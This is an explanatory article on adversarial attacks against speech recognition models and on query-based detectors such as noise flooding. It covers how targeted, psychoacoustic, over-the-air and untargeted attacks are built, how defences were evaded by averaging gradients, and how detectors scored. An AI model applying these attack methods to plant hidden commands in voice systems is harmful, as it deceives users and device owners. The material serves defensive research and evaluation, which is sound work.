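# Noise flooding and other query-based detectors of adversarial speech: how they work and what they cost

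## Adversarial speech and the idea of testing an input by querying the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while people notice little or no change. Most early research concerned images. In speech, a listener might hear "yes" in an adversarial recording while a voice-controlled device registers "no". Some defences leave the speech model unchanged and run it on both the recording and altered copies to see whether the output changes. Each run is called a query, each altered copy is a probe, and a detector that works this way is a query-based detector. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) introduced noise flooding, which adds increasingly loud random noise to the recording and treats an early change in output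 as a sign of tampering.

### How speech models turn sound into output

The simplest speech model is a keyword classifier, which returns one label from a short list. Rajaratnam and Kalita worked with the Speech Commands model, a small neural network for one-second clips of single words such as "yes", "stop" or "left". The software first converts the clip into features that describe the energy in each frequency band at each moment. The network then gives every label a probability and outputs the most probable one. It mislabels about 10% of the clips in its own dataset even without an attacker.

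A full speech recogniser has to produce a sentence, and nobody can list all possible sentences in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, describe how DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, does this. It takes audio with 16,000 samples per second, cuts it into 50 frames per second and computes frequency features for each frame. A neural network, the acoustic model, then gives a probability for every token in each frame. DeepSpeech's tokens are the letters, the space and a blank. A decoder turns these probabilities into a transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token in each frame, merges repeats and drops blanks, so that the frames h, h, e, l, blank, l, o become "hello". Beam search follows several candidate sequences and picks the most likely phrase.

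Other recognisers vary this scheme. *DistriBlock* (2023), by Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher, uses recognisers with between 32 and 21,128 possible tokens, which stand for characters or pieces of words. Some add a language model that favours plausible word sequences. Kaldi, an open toolkit, uses its network only to score phonetic units, then finds the words by searching a graph of grammar and vocabulary. For *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues partly reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo's firmware, and their results indicated that the device ran Kaldi.

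For a keyword classifier, a defender can simply define a change of output, or flip, as a change of label. A full recogniser may swap "a" for "the" after a trivial disturbance, so the defender has to decide how much two transcripts must differ to count as a flip.

### The attacks

With x for the original recording, δ for the alteration and f for the speech model, an adversarial example x′ satisfies

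x′ = x + δ, with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and δ small.

An untargeted attack needs only this wrong output. A targeted attack must also make f(x′) equal an output the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on recognisers mostly uninteresting, because a misspelt word does little for an adversary. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) considered a different attacker, a dissident who wants to escape automated telephone surveillance and for whom any wrong transcript is enough.

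Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. White-box attackers know its structure and parameters, so they can compute gradients, which show how to change each audio sample to push the output in a given direction. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and read outputs, or build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

Six kinds of attack recur in tests of detectors.

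In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked the Speech Commands model with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of noisy copies of a clip and combines the best ones to make new copies. The algorithm maximises the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen label. It needs only black-box access, but that access must include the model's probability for every label. The attack succeeded in 87% of attempts, and listeners still gave the original label to 89% of the clips they heard.

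Carlini and Wagner's attack is white-box and targeted. It minimises the size of the alteration together with a loss that falls as the attacker's chosen sentence becomes more probable. Against DeepSpeech it succeeded every time and took about an hour of computing per example.

Psychoacoustic attacks measure the alteration with a model of human hearing instead of by plain loudness. A loud sound hides fainter sounds at nearby frequencies, and the attack minimises the part of the alteration that rises above the resulting hearing threshold while still making the model output the chosen text. Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi this way, and Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked a fully neural recogniser in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

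Projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from image research. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for it as a general-purpose attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD is a white-box attack, and is untargeted in the speech tests. It maximizes the model's error on the correct answer within a fixed limit on the size of the alteration.

Abdullah and colleagues' Kenansville attack is untargeted and black-box. It discards the faintest components of the sound and searches for the smallest amount it can remove to cause a wrong transcript. In their word-level tests, it needs at most 15 queries per recording.

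An attack played through a loudspeaker must still work after the room and the microphone have altered the sound. The attacker cannot know the real room, so they minimise the average loss over many simulated ones. Qin and colleagues got this to work only in simulation, while *Imperio* (2019) reports successful playback to Kaldi in real rooms. Such attacks are still hard to make quiet. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) optimised over more than 700 simulated rooms. In its best configuration, four out of ten playbacks were transcribed as exactly the target text, but the alteration was still audible as noise.

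Recognisers have improved greatly since 2018 but remain vulnerable. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and a psychoacoustic attack against twelve English-language models, including versions of OpenAI's Whisper and a recogniser based on the pretrained network wav2vec 2.0. When the models ran as the attacker expected, eleven produced the attacker's sentences with under 0.5% of the words wrong, and the other, a version of Whisper, got about 10% wrong. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured untargeted damage. The small version of Whisper got 4.75% of words wrong on clean speech and between 39.5% and 99.5% under six attacks. These are open models that the attacker could inspect, which is the easiest case. However, the attack that Liao and colleagues designed on small Whisper also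 raised the error rate to 53% on the large version, which they had not used to design it.

### The shared premise

Query-based detectors all assume that a model's output is less stable for an adversarial example than for a benign input, meaning a recording that nobody has manipulated, whether clean or naturally noisy. Carlini and Wagner reported alongside their attack that random noise faint enough to leave the transcripts of normal recordings intact stopped their adversarial examples from producing the planted text. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) also notes that noise too faint to hear undoes most of Carlini and Wagner's examples.

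There is also some evidence that benign speech tolerates noise. Abdullah and colleagues added white noise to 100 single-word clips and sent them to Google's speech service. The noise lowered a standard quality score to 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the service mistranscribed only 35% of the clips. Still, a defender who added this much noise would also change the transcriptions of about a third of benign clips.

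Geometry explains why the premise should often hold. Each recording can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per audio sample. A decision boundary is a surface that separates recordings to which the model gives different outputs, and a recording's margin is its distance from the nearest boundary. An attack that keeps δ as small as possible tends to stop just past a boundary, so the adversarial recording has a small margin. Ordinary speech usually lies further from any boundary, though a mumbled or noisy clip may not.

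The definition of an adversarial example does not require a small margin, however. Carlini and Wagner also built examples that survive random noise, but these needed an alteration about 10 decibels louder. Attacks played through a loudspeaker must tolerate disturbance to work. PGD drives the error as high as its limit allows, so it has no particular tendency to stop near the boundary. The premise tends to hold for attacks that alter the audio no more than necessary, and a detector built on it should do best against those.

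### Three ways to measure stability

Noise flooding adds random noise to a recording, raising the level step by step until the model's output changes. The level at which it changes is the flooding score, and a low score suggests that the recording is adversarial. Benign recordings should generally take more queries than adversarial ones because they are more stable.

A defender can instead fix the number of probes in advance, which makes the amount of computation predictable, and measure how much the output changes. The temporal-dependency detector of Yang and colleagues, which Abdullah and colleagues tested against their own attack, transcribes the first half of a recording, then the whole recording, and checks whether the two transcripts agree. In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues run the same model on unaltered audio at three levels of numerical precision. The changes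 in rounding often disrupt a transcript planted by an attacker but barely affect a benign one. However, an adversarial example that withstands the chosen probes will look benign.

The remaining option is to attack the incoming recording oneself, searching for the smallest change that flips the output. The size of any change that flips the output is an upper bound on the margin. Random noise gives only a loose bound because it seldom points toward the nearest boundary, and a directed search gives a tighter one. The search may need many queries, or gradients, which the model's owner can usually compute.

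*DistriBlock*, a frequent comparison in the experiments, runs the model once and checks the token probabilities for signs of uncertainty, so it is not a query-based detector in this sense.

### How to read the results

An invented example shows how the usual measures of a detector are related. Suppose a detector flags every clip with a flooding score below 300. If five adversarial clips score 50, 100, 100, 200 and 500, and ten benign clips score 150, 250, 350, 600, 650, 700, 800, 850, 900 and 950, the detector catches four of the five adversarial clips and wrongly flags two of the benign ones.

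| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of adversarial clips that the detector flags | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged clips that are adversarial | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| False positive rate | Share of benign clips wrongly flagged | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random adversarial clip looks more suspicious than a random benign one | 46 of 50 pairs, or 0.92 |

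AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with a high AUROC of 0.92, the detector in this example raises false alarms on a fifth of the benign clips. Lowering the threshold to 150 removes the false alarms but reduces recall to 60%. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. With 100 benign clips instead of ten and the same false positive rate, the detector would raise 20 false alarms and four correct ones, so precision would drop to 17%, while recall and AUROC would stay the same. Rajaratnam and Kalita tested on 856 adversarial and 900 benign clips, a far higher share of attacks than any ordinary service is likely to see.

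Word error rate is the number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn a transcript into a reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "turn off the kitchen light" and the model returns "turn of the light", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, or 40%. Character error rate does the same with characters and gives 9 out of 26, or 35%. An untargeted attacker wants a high error rate against the true words, while a targeted attacker wants zero against the planted ones. Several detectors measure instability by the error rate between two of the model's own transcripts.

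Signal-to-noise ratio measures how strong the speech is relative to the alteration. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²), in decibels, where ‖x‖² is the energy of the speech and ‖δ‖² is the energy of the alteration. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the energy of the alteration, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. Under a 20-decibel limit, Xie and colleagues raised the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from about 2% to 35.6%. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest sample of the alteration with the loudest sample of the speech and write the result as a negative number, so their average of −31 decibels means the alteration's peak is about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. Neither figure measures exactly what a listener would notice, since a psychoacoustic attack can hide a fairly strong alteration under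 louder sounds.

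## How noise flooding estimates the noise needed to change a prediction

### From pixels to sound

Noise flooding grew out of pixel deflection, a defence for image classifiers that Prakash, Moran and colleagues proposed in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018). Pixel deflection overwrites a randomly chosen pixel with another picked at random from a small square around it, and repeats this a fixed number of times. A clean image kept its label even when the researchers replaced 1% of its pixels, ten times as many as the defence replaces. On adversarial images, the same treatment often restored the correct label. To limit the damage to clean images, Prakash and colleagues steered most replacements away from the region where the object seemed to be, then smoothed the result with a denoising step. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*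 (2018) later showed that an attacker who knows of the defence can defeat it.

Rajaratnam and Kalita adopted this work's premise that benign inputs withstand noise better than adversarial ones, and expected it to hold for sound too. Pixel deflection applies a fixed amount of disturbance and uses the resulting label, whereas noise flooding measures how much disturbance it takes to change the label. Rajaratnam and Kalita left out the denoising step, which they mention as a possible way to reduce false alarms, and replaced the map of the object with a choice of frequency band. Most of the information in speech is at low frequencies, while adversarial noise, they argue, is not confined to any band, so adding noise to different bands might reveal different things.

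### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm needs a recording x, a model, a step size s, a maximum noise level ε_max and, optionally, a frequency band. The recording is a list of n whole numbers, and a one-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has n = 16,000. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on x and store the label.
2. Set the noise level ε to zero.
3. Raise ε by s.
4. Draw n random integers, each equally likely to take any value from −ε to ε.
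5. If the user has chosen a band, pass these integers through a band-pass filter, which removes the frequencies outside it.
6. Add the result to x and run the model on the sum.
7. If the label is still the stored one and ε is below ε_max, return to step 3. Otherwise stop and report ε as the flooding score.

Rajaratnam and Kalita used a step size of 50, so the noise levels were 50, 100, 150 and so on. Samples in 16-bit audio range from −32,768 to 32,767, so the first few levels were very faint.

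Some details of the procedure affect what the score means. Step 4 draws new noise at every level instead of amplifying the old noise, so each level is a separate random trial. Step 7 checks only whether the label differs from the stored one, so if an attacker has turned "yes" into "no", a change back to "yes" counts the same as a change to "left". A clip whose label never changes gets the score ε_max, the same as a clip whose label first changes at the last level. After the initial run, the search takes at most ε_max/s queries, rounded up, so a larger step s saves computation but gives a coarser score.

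### From scores to a verdict

Audio with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Rajaratnam and Kalita tested five variants of the algorithm, one with unfiltered noise and four with noise limited to one band each (0–2,000, 2,000–4,000, 4,000–6,000 and 6,000–8,000 Hz). They set each variant's threshold using its scores for 816 adversarial and 900 benign training clips.

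They chose the threshold with the greatest information gain. A threshold splits the training clips into two groups, and its information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Entropy measures uncertainty about whether a clip in a group is adversarial. It is 1 bit if half of the group is adversarial and 0 if all or none of it is.

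In the earlier invented example of five adversarial and ten benign clips, a threshold of 300 gives an information gain of 0.25 bits. A threshold of 150 gives 0.40 bits and catches three of the five attacks without a false alarm. Any threshold between 500 and 600 gives the highest gain, 0.41 bits, and catches all five attacks, but also flags three of the ten benign clips. Information gain doesn't measure the harm caused by false alarms. It also depends on the proportion of attacks in the training set, which was nearly half in Rajaratnam and Kalita's. A lower threshold would probably suit a service that rarely receives attacks.

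Rajaratnam and Kalita then combined the five variants. The simplest method is a majority vote, which labels a clip adversarial if at least three of the five detectors flag it. They also tested every possible minimum number of votes on the training clips and kept the one with the best F1 score, which was four. Voting discards information because a score just below a detector's threshold counts as much as one far below it, and because all bands have equal weight. The other methods therefore use the five scores directly, with decision trees, which classify a clip by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its scores. Random forest takes a vote among many trees. AdaBoost adds simple classifiers one at a time, giving more weight to the clips that earlier ones got wrong, and XGBoost adds trees that correct the remaining error of the trees before them. XGBoost had the highest F1 score, with 91.8%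 precision and 93.5% recall.

### What the score measures

Rajaratnam and Kalita did not analyse how the flooding score relates to the margin, but in a simple case the relation follows from basic probability. Suppose that the decision boundary nearest to a recording is flat and that the margin, d, is the straight-line distance to it. Only the component of the noise at right angles to the boundary affects the output, which flips when this component exceeds d.

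Let w be the direction at right angles to the boundary, as a vector of length 1, and let η be the noise. The component is then

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Each ηᵢ is uniform between −ε and ε, so its mean is zero and its variance is about ε²/3. The squares of the wᵢ add up to 1, so the whole sum also has variance ε²/3, however many samples there are. A sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. The chance of a flip at noise level ε is therefore

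P(flip) = Q(d√3/ε),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same relation for normally distributed noise, with the standard deviation σ in place of ε/√3.

The chance of a flip is 4% at ε = d and 28% at ε = 3d. For a single flat boundary, it never exceeds 50%, because half of all noise vectors point away from the boundary. No level of noise guarantees a flip, but the algorithm eventually finds one because it makes many attempts.

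The noise that flips the prediction is also much larger than the smallest change that would flip it. Its total length is about ε√(n/3), but it is spread over n directions, and only about 1/√n of that length lies along the direction of the smallest change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change to flip the prediction of a classifier with flat boundaries, and extended the result to boundaries that curve only slightly. For a one-second clip, √n is about 126, so a recording can be very close to a boundary and still withstand a lot of random noise.

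The result holds up well on image classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues tested a more general version, in which they picked m random directions and looked for the smallest change to the input that used only those directions and altered the prediction. The theory predicts a change √(n/m) times as large as the margin. On four combinations of network and dataset, the average measured change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. However, they always searched at least a hundredth of all dimensions, whereas flooding tries a single random direction at each noise level.

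Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) ran the test closest to flooding in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. Their analysis covers noise drawn uniformly from a cube, which is what step 4 of the algorithm produces. Using 200 photographs and a large image network, they measured how strong this noise had to be to change an image's label 1.5% of the time, and their theory predicted the values accurately. They note an exception for classifiers that depend on only one coordinate of the input. The problem is then one-dimensional, so the factor of √n disappears and the normal approximation fails. Speech features average over many samples, so this exception is unlikely to matter much for audio.

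### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated from the formula, not measured on a model. The calculation assumes one flat boundary, unfiltered noise and a step size of 50. Since each level uses fresh noise, the chance that the label stays the same through several levels is the product of the chances that it stays the same at each one.

For an input with d = 200, the chance of a flip is 0.03% at level 100, 4% at level 200, 12% at level 300 and 19% at level 400. Multiplying the chances of survival shows that 52% of runs get past level 400 and 40% get past level 450. The median score is therefore 450, which takes nine queries after the initial run. For an input with d = 2,000, the median is 2,350 after 47 queries. Repeating the calculation for other step sizes gives the following:

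| Step size | Median score for d = 200 | Queries | Median score for d = 2,000 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 27 | 1,780 | 178 |
| 50 | 450 | 9 | 2,350 | 47 |
| 100 | 600 | 6 | 2,700 | 27 |

The score depends on the step size. With smaller steps, the detector draws noise more times before reaching any given level, so the prediction has more chances to flip early. A threshold learned with one step size is therefore wrong for another, even on the same model and recordings. Shortening the step to get a more precise score also lowers all the scores.

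The score is also random. With a step size of 50, the input with d = 200 scores between 300 and 650 in about three runs out of four. It scores 250 or less in 13% of runs and 700 or more in 11%. A recording near the threshold can pass on one run and fail on the next. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation but require more queries. Part of the five-band ensembles' advantage may come from the same effect, since they combine five independent runs. Rajaratnam and Kalita did not compare them with five runs of unfiltered flooding, which would have shown how much the bands contribute.

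The score also needs correction before it can be used as an estimate of the margin. At a step size of 50, an input with ten times the margin has a median score only about five times as high. This is because the input with the larger margin goes through dozens of noise levels at which a flip is unlikely but possible, and these small chances add up. At its median score, the chance of a flip in a single draw is only 7%, compared with 22% for the input with the smaller margin. Scores still tend to rank inputs by margin as long as the boundaries are flat and the settings are the same, and ranking is what matters for a detector that only has to separate two groups.

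### Why scores from different bands are not comparable

Uniform random noise has equal power at all frequencies. A filter that keeps 2,000 of the 8,000 Hz therefore removes about three quarters of the noise power. The algorithm does not scale the noise back up, so at the same ε the filtered noise has about half the root-mean-square amplitude. A score of 450 in one band means much less added noise than an unfiltered score of 450.

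Correcting for power would not make the scores comparable, however. What matters is how sensitive the boundary is to the band in question. Let ρ be the share of the squared length of w that lies within the band. With an ideal filter, the chance of a flip becomes

P(flip) = Q(d√3/(ε√ρ)),

so the recording behaves as though its margin were d/√ρ. Franceschi and colleagues derive a similar dependence for normally distributed noise with any spectrum.

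For the input with d = 200 and a step size of 50, a recording at the same distance from the boundary can get very different median scores, depending on how sensitive the boundary is to the chosen band. If the boundary is equally sensitive to all four bands, ρ is a quarter and the median rises from 450 to 700. If only 1% of the sensitivity lies in the chosen band, the median rises to 2,350. If the boundary depends entirely on that band, the median stays at 450, even though the filter has removed most of the noise.

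A detector therefore needs a separate threshold for each band. The five scores together also carry more information than any one of them, because they indicate roughly which frequencies the prediction depends on. Unlike adding up votes, a decision tree can use this information, for example by flagging clips that are fragile in a band where benign speech is usually stable.

### Where the flat-boundary model may fail

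The flat-boundary model can be wrong about individual inputs even when it is right on average. Ford and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest error with the noise level that caused 1% errors, for several image classifiers, and most inputs lay close to the model's prediction. But for one photograph, the errors caused by noise implied a boundary at distance 0.246. An attack targeting the same label as those errors found one at 0.189, while an attack free to choose any label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the implied distance, because random noise had mostly produced a different label from that of the nearest error.

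The predicted label also has boundaries with several other labels. If nine flat boundaries all lay at d = 200 in unrelated directions, the median score in the example would fall from 450 to 250. A clip whose word resembles many other labels could therefore score lower than a clip with the same margin whose word resembles only one.

Curvature is a more serious problem than it looks. Noise has a small component in each of thousands of directions along the boundary, and a slight bend in each of them adds up. For a smooth boundary, noise at level ε meets the boundary at a distance of roughly

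d + (ε²/6) × (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ₋₁),

where the κᵢ are the curvatures in the different directions, positive where the boundary bends away from the recording. Suppose the average curvature is one millionth, so that the boundary bends like a sphere with a radius of a million amplitude units. This is about 30 times the length of the noise at level 450. The correction at that level is still 540, well over the margin of 200. Fawzi and colleagues' proof for curved boundaries is correspondingly demanding: for a single random direction, it requires a radius of curvature at least 5n times the margin, which is 80,000 times for a one-second clip. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and curvatures of opposite sign can cancel.

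Recent measurements of how flat real boundaries are have given mixed results. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined image classifiers with ten labels. Starting from an ordinary image, they found the direction in which a boundary was nearest, then the nearest boundary in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions, all at right angles to each other. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly. A single flat boundary would offer just one such direction, because every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries, one for each other label, would offer at most nine. So the boundaries must bend, at least near the directions an attacker would choose. Paiton and colleagues found much less curvature in random directions, which suits flooding better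 because its noise is random. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others.

All of these measurements concern images, and speech models may behave differently. The Speech Commands model's features measure energy, which grows with the square of the signal, so random noise raises them on average, whether it moves individual samples up or down. With a flat boundary in the space of audio samples, half of all noise vectors would push the recording further from a flip. If the boundary depends on energy, for example because hiss makes one word resemble another, almost all sufficiently loud noise will push the recording in the same direction. The chance of a flip could then rise well above 50%, and the score would depend more on how the model treats hiss than on the margin.

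The evidence hardest to reconcile with flat decision boundaries comes from adversarial inputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, attacked an image classifier with PGD and estimated the distance to the nearest boundary before and after. The adversarial images were slightly further away, at 0.37 on average against 0.27 for the natural ones. If the boundaries were flat, the adversarial images should have been a little more stable under noise. Instead, noise pushed the model's scores back towards the original label, which exposed the attack. Roth and colleagues' explanation is that the attack finds a narrow, cone-shaped region in which the model gives the wrong label. The original label's region surrounds the cone on most sides, so a step in almost any random direction leads back towards it.

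*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) also treats closeness to a boundary and sensitivity to noise as separate properties, and it measures them with separate tests. It describes natural images as close to boundaries with other labels but resistant to random noise, because the regions of error around them are sparse. Paiton and colleagues agree that natural images lie close to a boundary, but they dispute part of this account because they found the boundary close across a large range of directions, not just at isolated protrusions.

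These findings suggest that noise flooding may work for a different reason from the one usually given, and perhaps against more attacks. A low score could mean that the recording has a small margin, or that it sits in a narrow pocket with a margin no smaller than usual. Rajaratnam and Kalita did not measure margins, so their results do not distinguish the two. If the second explanation is right, flooding might also catch attacks like PGD that do not stop just past the boundary. However, Roth and colleagues' test uses the model's scores for every label, and noise usually shifted these towards the original label without making it the top-scoring one. Noise flooding detects only a change in the top-scoring label, so it would miss the same shift at low noise levels.

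### Noise that protects the transcript instead

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) takes the term "noise flooding" from Rajaratnam and Kalita but uses it for a defence that alters recordings instead of detecting attacks. This defence, called mel domain noise flooding, converts the recording into a mel spectrogram, a table of energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. It adds normally distributed noise to the table, and a neural network then generates new audio from the result. The recogniser transcribes only the new audio. The defence processes every recording this way, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, and does not try a series of noise levels or compute a score.

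The noise level here is a fixed setting that trades protection against accuracy on benign speech. Mehlman and colleagues tested the method on DeepSpeech2, a successor to DeepSpeech, which they retrained to cope with the generated audio. Under the strongest of three untargeted PGD attacks that limited the total energy of the alteration, the word error rate was 87.9% without a defence. Regenerating the audio with a network called MelGAN, but without noise, lowered it only to 84.2%. Adding the noise lowered it to 52.4%, but it rose to 63.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over five runs to allow for the randomness. On benign speech, the full defence raised the error rate from 11.0% to 16.0%.

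The benefit of the noise depended on the rest of the system. With a different generator, WaveGAN, regeneration alone reduced the error rate under the same attack to 39.2%, and adding noise made no useful difference. The benefit also depended on how the noise was distributed over frequencies. Mehlman and colleagues found that PGD alterations were strongest at low frequencies, contrary to Rajaratnam and Kalita's assumption about adversarial noise in general, and shaped their noise to match. The shaped noise helped against the attack used to derive its shape, where noise spread evenly over frequencies left the error rate at 64.0%. Against a PGD attack that limited the largest change to any sample, evenly spread noise did far better, with an error rate of 25.8%, compared with 65.6% for shaped noise.

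A protective filter makes every transcript somewhat worse, even for users whom nobody is attacking, while a detector leaves the original transcript alone and inconveniences only the users whose recordings it flags. However, the detector has to run the model repeatedly to decide which recordings to flag.

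## How accurately noise flooding detects attacks

Most of the evidence comes from three controlled experiments. Rajaratnam and Kalita tested their own method, noise flooding, on a ten-word classifier, where it caught more than nine in ten attacks. Developers of competing detectors later tested it twice on full recognisers. There it still separates targeted attacks from benign speech fairly well, but it does little better than chance against a version of the original test's genetic attack.

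### Ten spoken words

Rajaratnam and Kalita used ten words from the Speech Commands dataset, which give 90 pairs of a true word and a different target word. For each pair they made 20 adversarial clips with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, with at most 500 rounds per clip. The model still gave the original label to 128 of the 1,800 clips. They left these out, which is reasonable because a clip that does not fool the model is not an adversarial example. They divided the other 1,672 between the training and test sets.

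The paper reports precision, recall and F1, but not false positive rates. Those in the last column below are calculated from its figures and the size of the test set.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered noise | 89.8% | 93.1% | 0.914 | 10% |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 0.913 | 12% |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% | 0.905 | 12% |
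| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% | 0.893 | 14% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 0.865 | 19% |
| Majority vote of the five | 88.0% | 93.6% | 0.907 | 12% |
| Vote with learned minimum | 90.8% | 92.2% | 0.915 | 9% |
| Random forest | 90.9% | 93.1% | 0.920 | 9% |
| AdaBoost | 90.3% | 94.2% | 0.922 | 10% |
| XGBoost | 91.8% | 93.5% | 0.926 | 8% |

Based on its recall and precision, XGBoost wrongly flagged about 8% of the 900 benign test clips. Its recall was 93.5%, so it caught about 800 of the 856 adversarial clips. Its precision was 91.8%, so it flagged about 872 clips in total, of which about 72 were benign. With a sample of this size, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 10%.

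The choice of frequency band hardly affected recall, but the false positive rate nearly doubled between unfiltered noise and the highest band. Rajaratnam and Kalita attribute this to speech having most of its information at low frequencies. They did not test that explanation, though the results got steadily worse from the lowest band to the highest.

Rajaratnam and Kalita concluded that their combined detector outperformed existing audio defences. The closest competitor was an earlier detector they had built with another colleague, which alters a clip in several ways, such as compressing or filtering it, and counts how many alterations change the label. Its F1 score was 0.924, against 0.926 for the combined detector with XGBoost. This gap of 0.002 is too small to be meaningful, because sampling error alone gives an F1 score on this many clips a standard error of about 0.006. XGBoost made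 about 128 errors on the 1,756 test clips. The earlier detector's precision of 93.5% and recall of 91.2% imply about 129 errors if its test set had the same make-up. XGBoost's score is also slightly inflated because it was the best of five ensembles on the same test set.

XGBoost missed about 56 attacks and raised 72 false alarms, while the earlier detector would have missed about 75 and raised 54. A service more concerned about false alarms than missed attacks would therefore prefer the earlier detector. The ensemble scored 0.012 higher than a single unfiltered run, but that is only about twice the standard error of one score, so it is weak evidence that the extra bands help.

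In this experiment, the premise held for one small model and one attack. The test was also close to a best case for the detector, because the training and test clips came from the same attack. A real defender would rarely know which attack to expect.

### Seven full recognisers in four languages

In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues used noise flooding as a baseline for their own detector, which looks for uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. They tested seven recognisers with three kinds of architecture, covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The recordings came from audiobooks, a Mandarin speech corpus and a crowdsourced collection with natural background noise. From each dataset they picked 200 clips of up to five seconds, using 100 to choose settings and the other 100 for testing. Each test compared 100 benign clips with an adversarial version of each.

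Two of the five attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and a psychoacoustic attack, were targeted, and both almost always made the recogniser output the attacker's chosen sentence. The other three were untargeted. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven recognisers, the lowest and highest AUROC for a single recogniser, and the share of attacks that noise flooding detected at a fixed threshold. The percentages in the last column are averages of the counts that Pizarro and colleagues reported for each recogniser.

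| Attack | Type | Mean AUROC | Range | Caught at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Targeted | 0.896 | 0.873–0.935 | 99% |
| Psychoacoustic | Targeted | 0.902 | 0.875–0.945 | 99% |
| Kenansville | Untargeted | 0.816 | 0.751–0.904 | 77% |
| PGD | Untargeted | 0.796 | 0.671–0.875 | 58% |
| Genetic | Untargeted | 0.594 | 0.475–0.688 | 33% |

At that threshold, flooding also flagged 26% of the clean benign clips, so it was only slightly more likely to flag an adversarial clip from the genetic attack than a benign one.

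The results in the two targeted rows are not independent, because the first stage of the psychoacoustic attack is Carlini and Wagner's method. The similar scores suggest that noise flooding can still detect an attack when the alteration is hidden from listeners.

PGD was harder to detect than the targeted attacks, even though it ruined the transcripts. Word error rates were between 90% and 126%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. This fits the premise, since PGD has no particular tendency to stop near a boundary.

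### What the fixed threshold measured

Pizarro and colleagues also reported accuracy, the share of all clips that a detector classifies correctly. Noise flooding averaged 85.0% on the targeted attacks and 64.8% on the untargeted ones. With equal numbers of benign and adversarial clips, guessing would give 50%.

The paper describes the threshold as conservative, meaning that it should keep the false positive rate below 1%, where possible, while keeping the true positive rate at 50% or more. "Positive" must mean benign here, so the 1% limit applied to missed attacks, although most readers would take it as a limit on false alarms. A "true positive" was a benign clip that the detector let through. The detailed counts make sense only if the terms are read this way. For the Italian recogniser, flooding has 67 "true positives" on clean speech whichever of the five attacks it faces, and that number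 changes only when noisy speech replaces clean speech, while the number of "false positives" changes with the attack.

At this threshold, the detector caught 99% of targeted attacks but also flagged 26% of clean clips and 31% of noisy ones as attacks, which gave an accuracy of 85.0%. The false alarm rate varied widely between recognisers. On clean speech, it was about 10% for the two transformer models, similar to the rate in the original ten-word test, but 53% for a Mandarin recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0.

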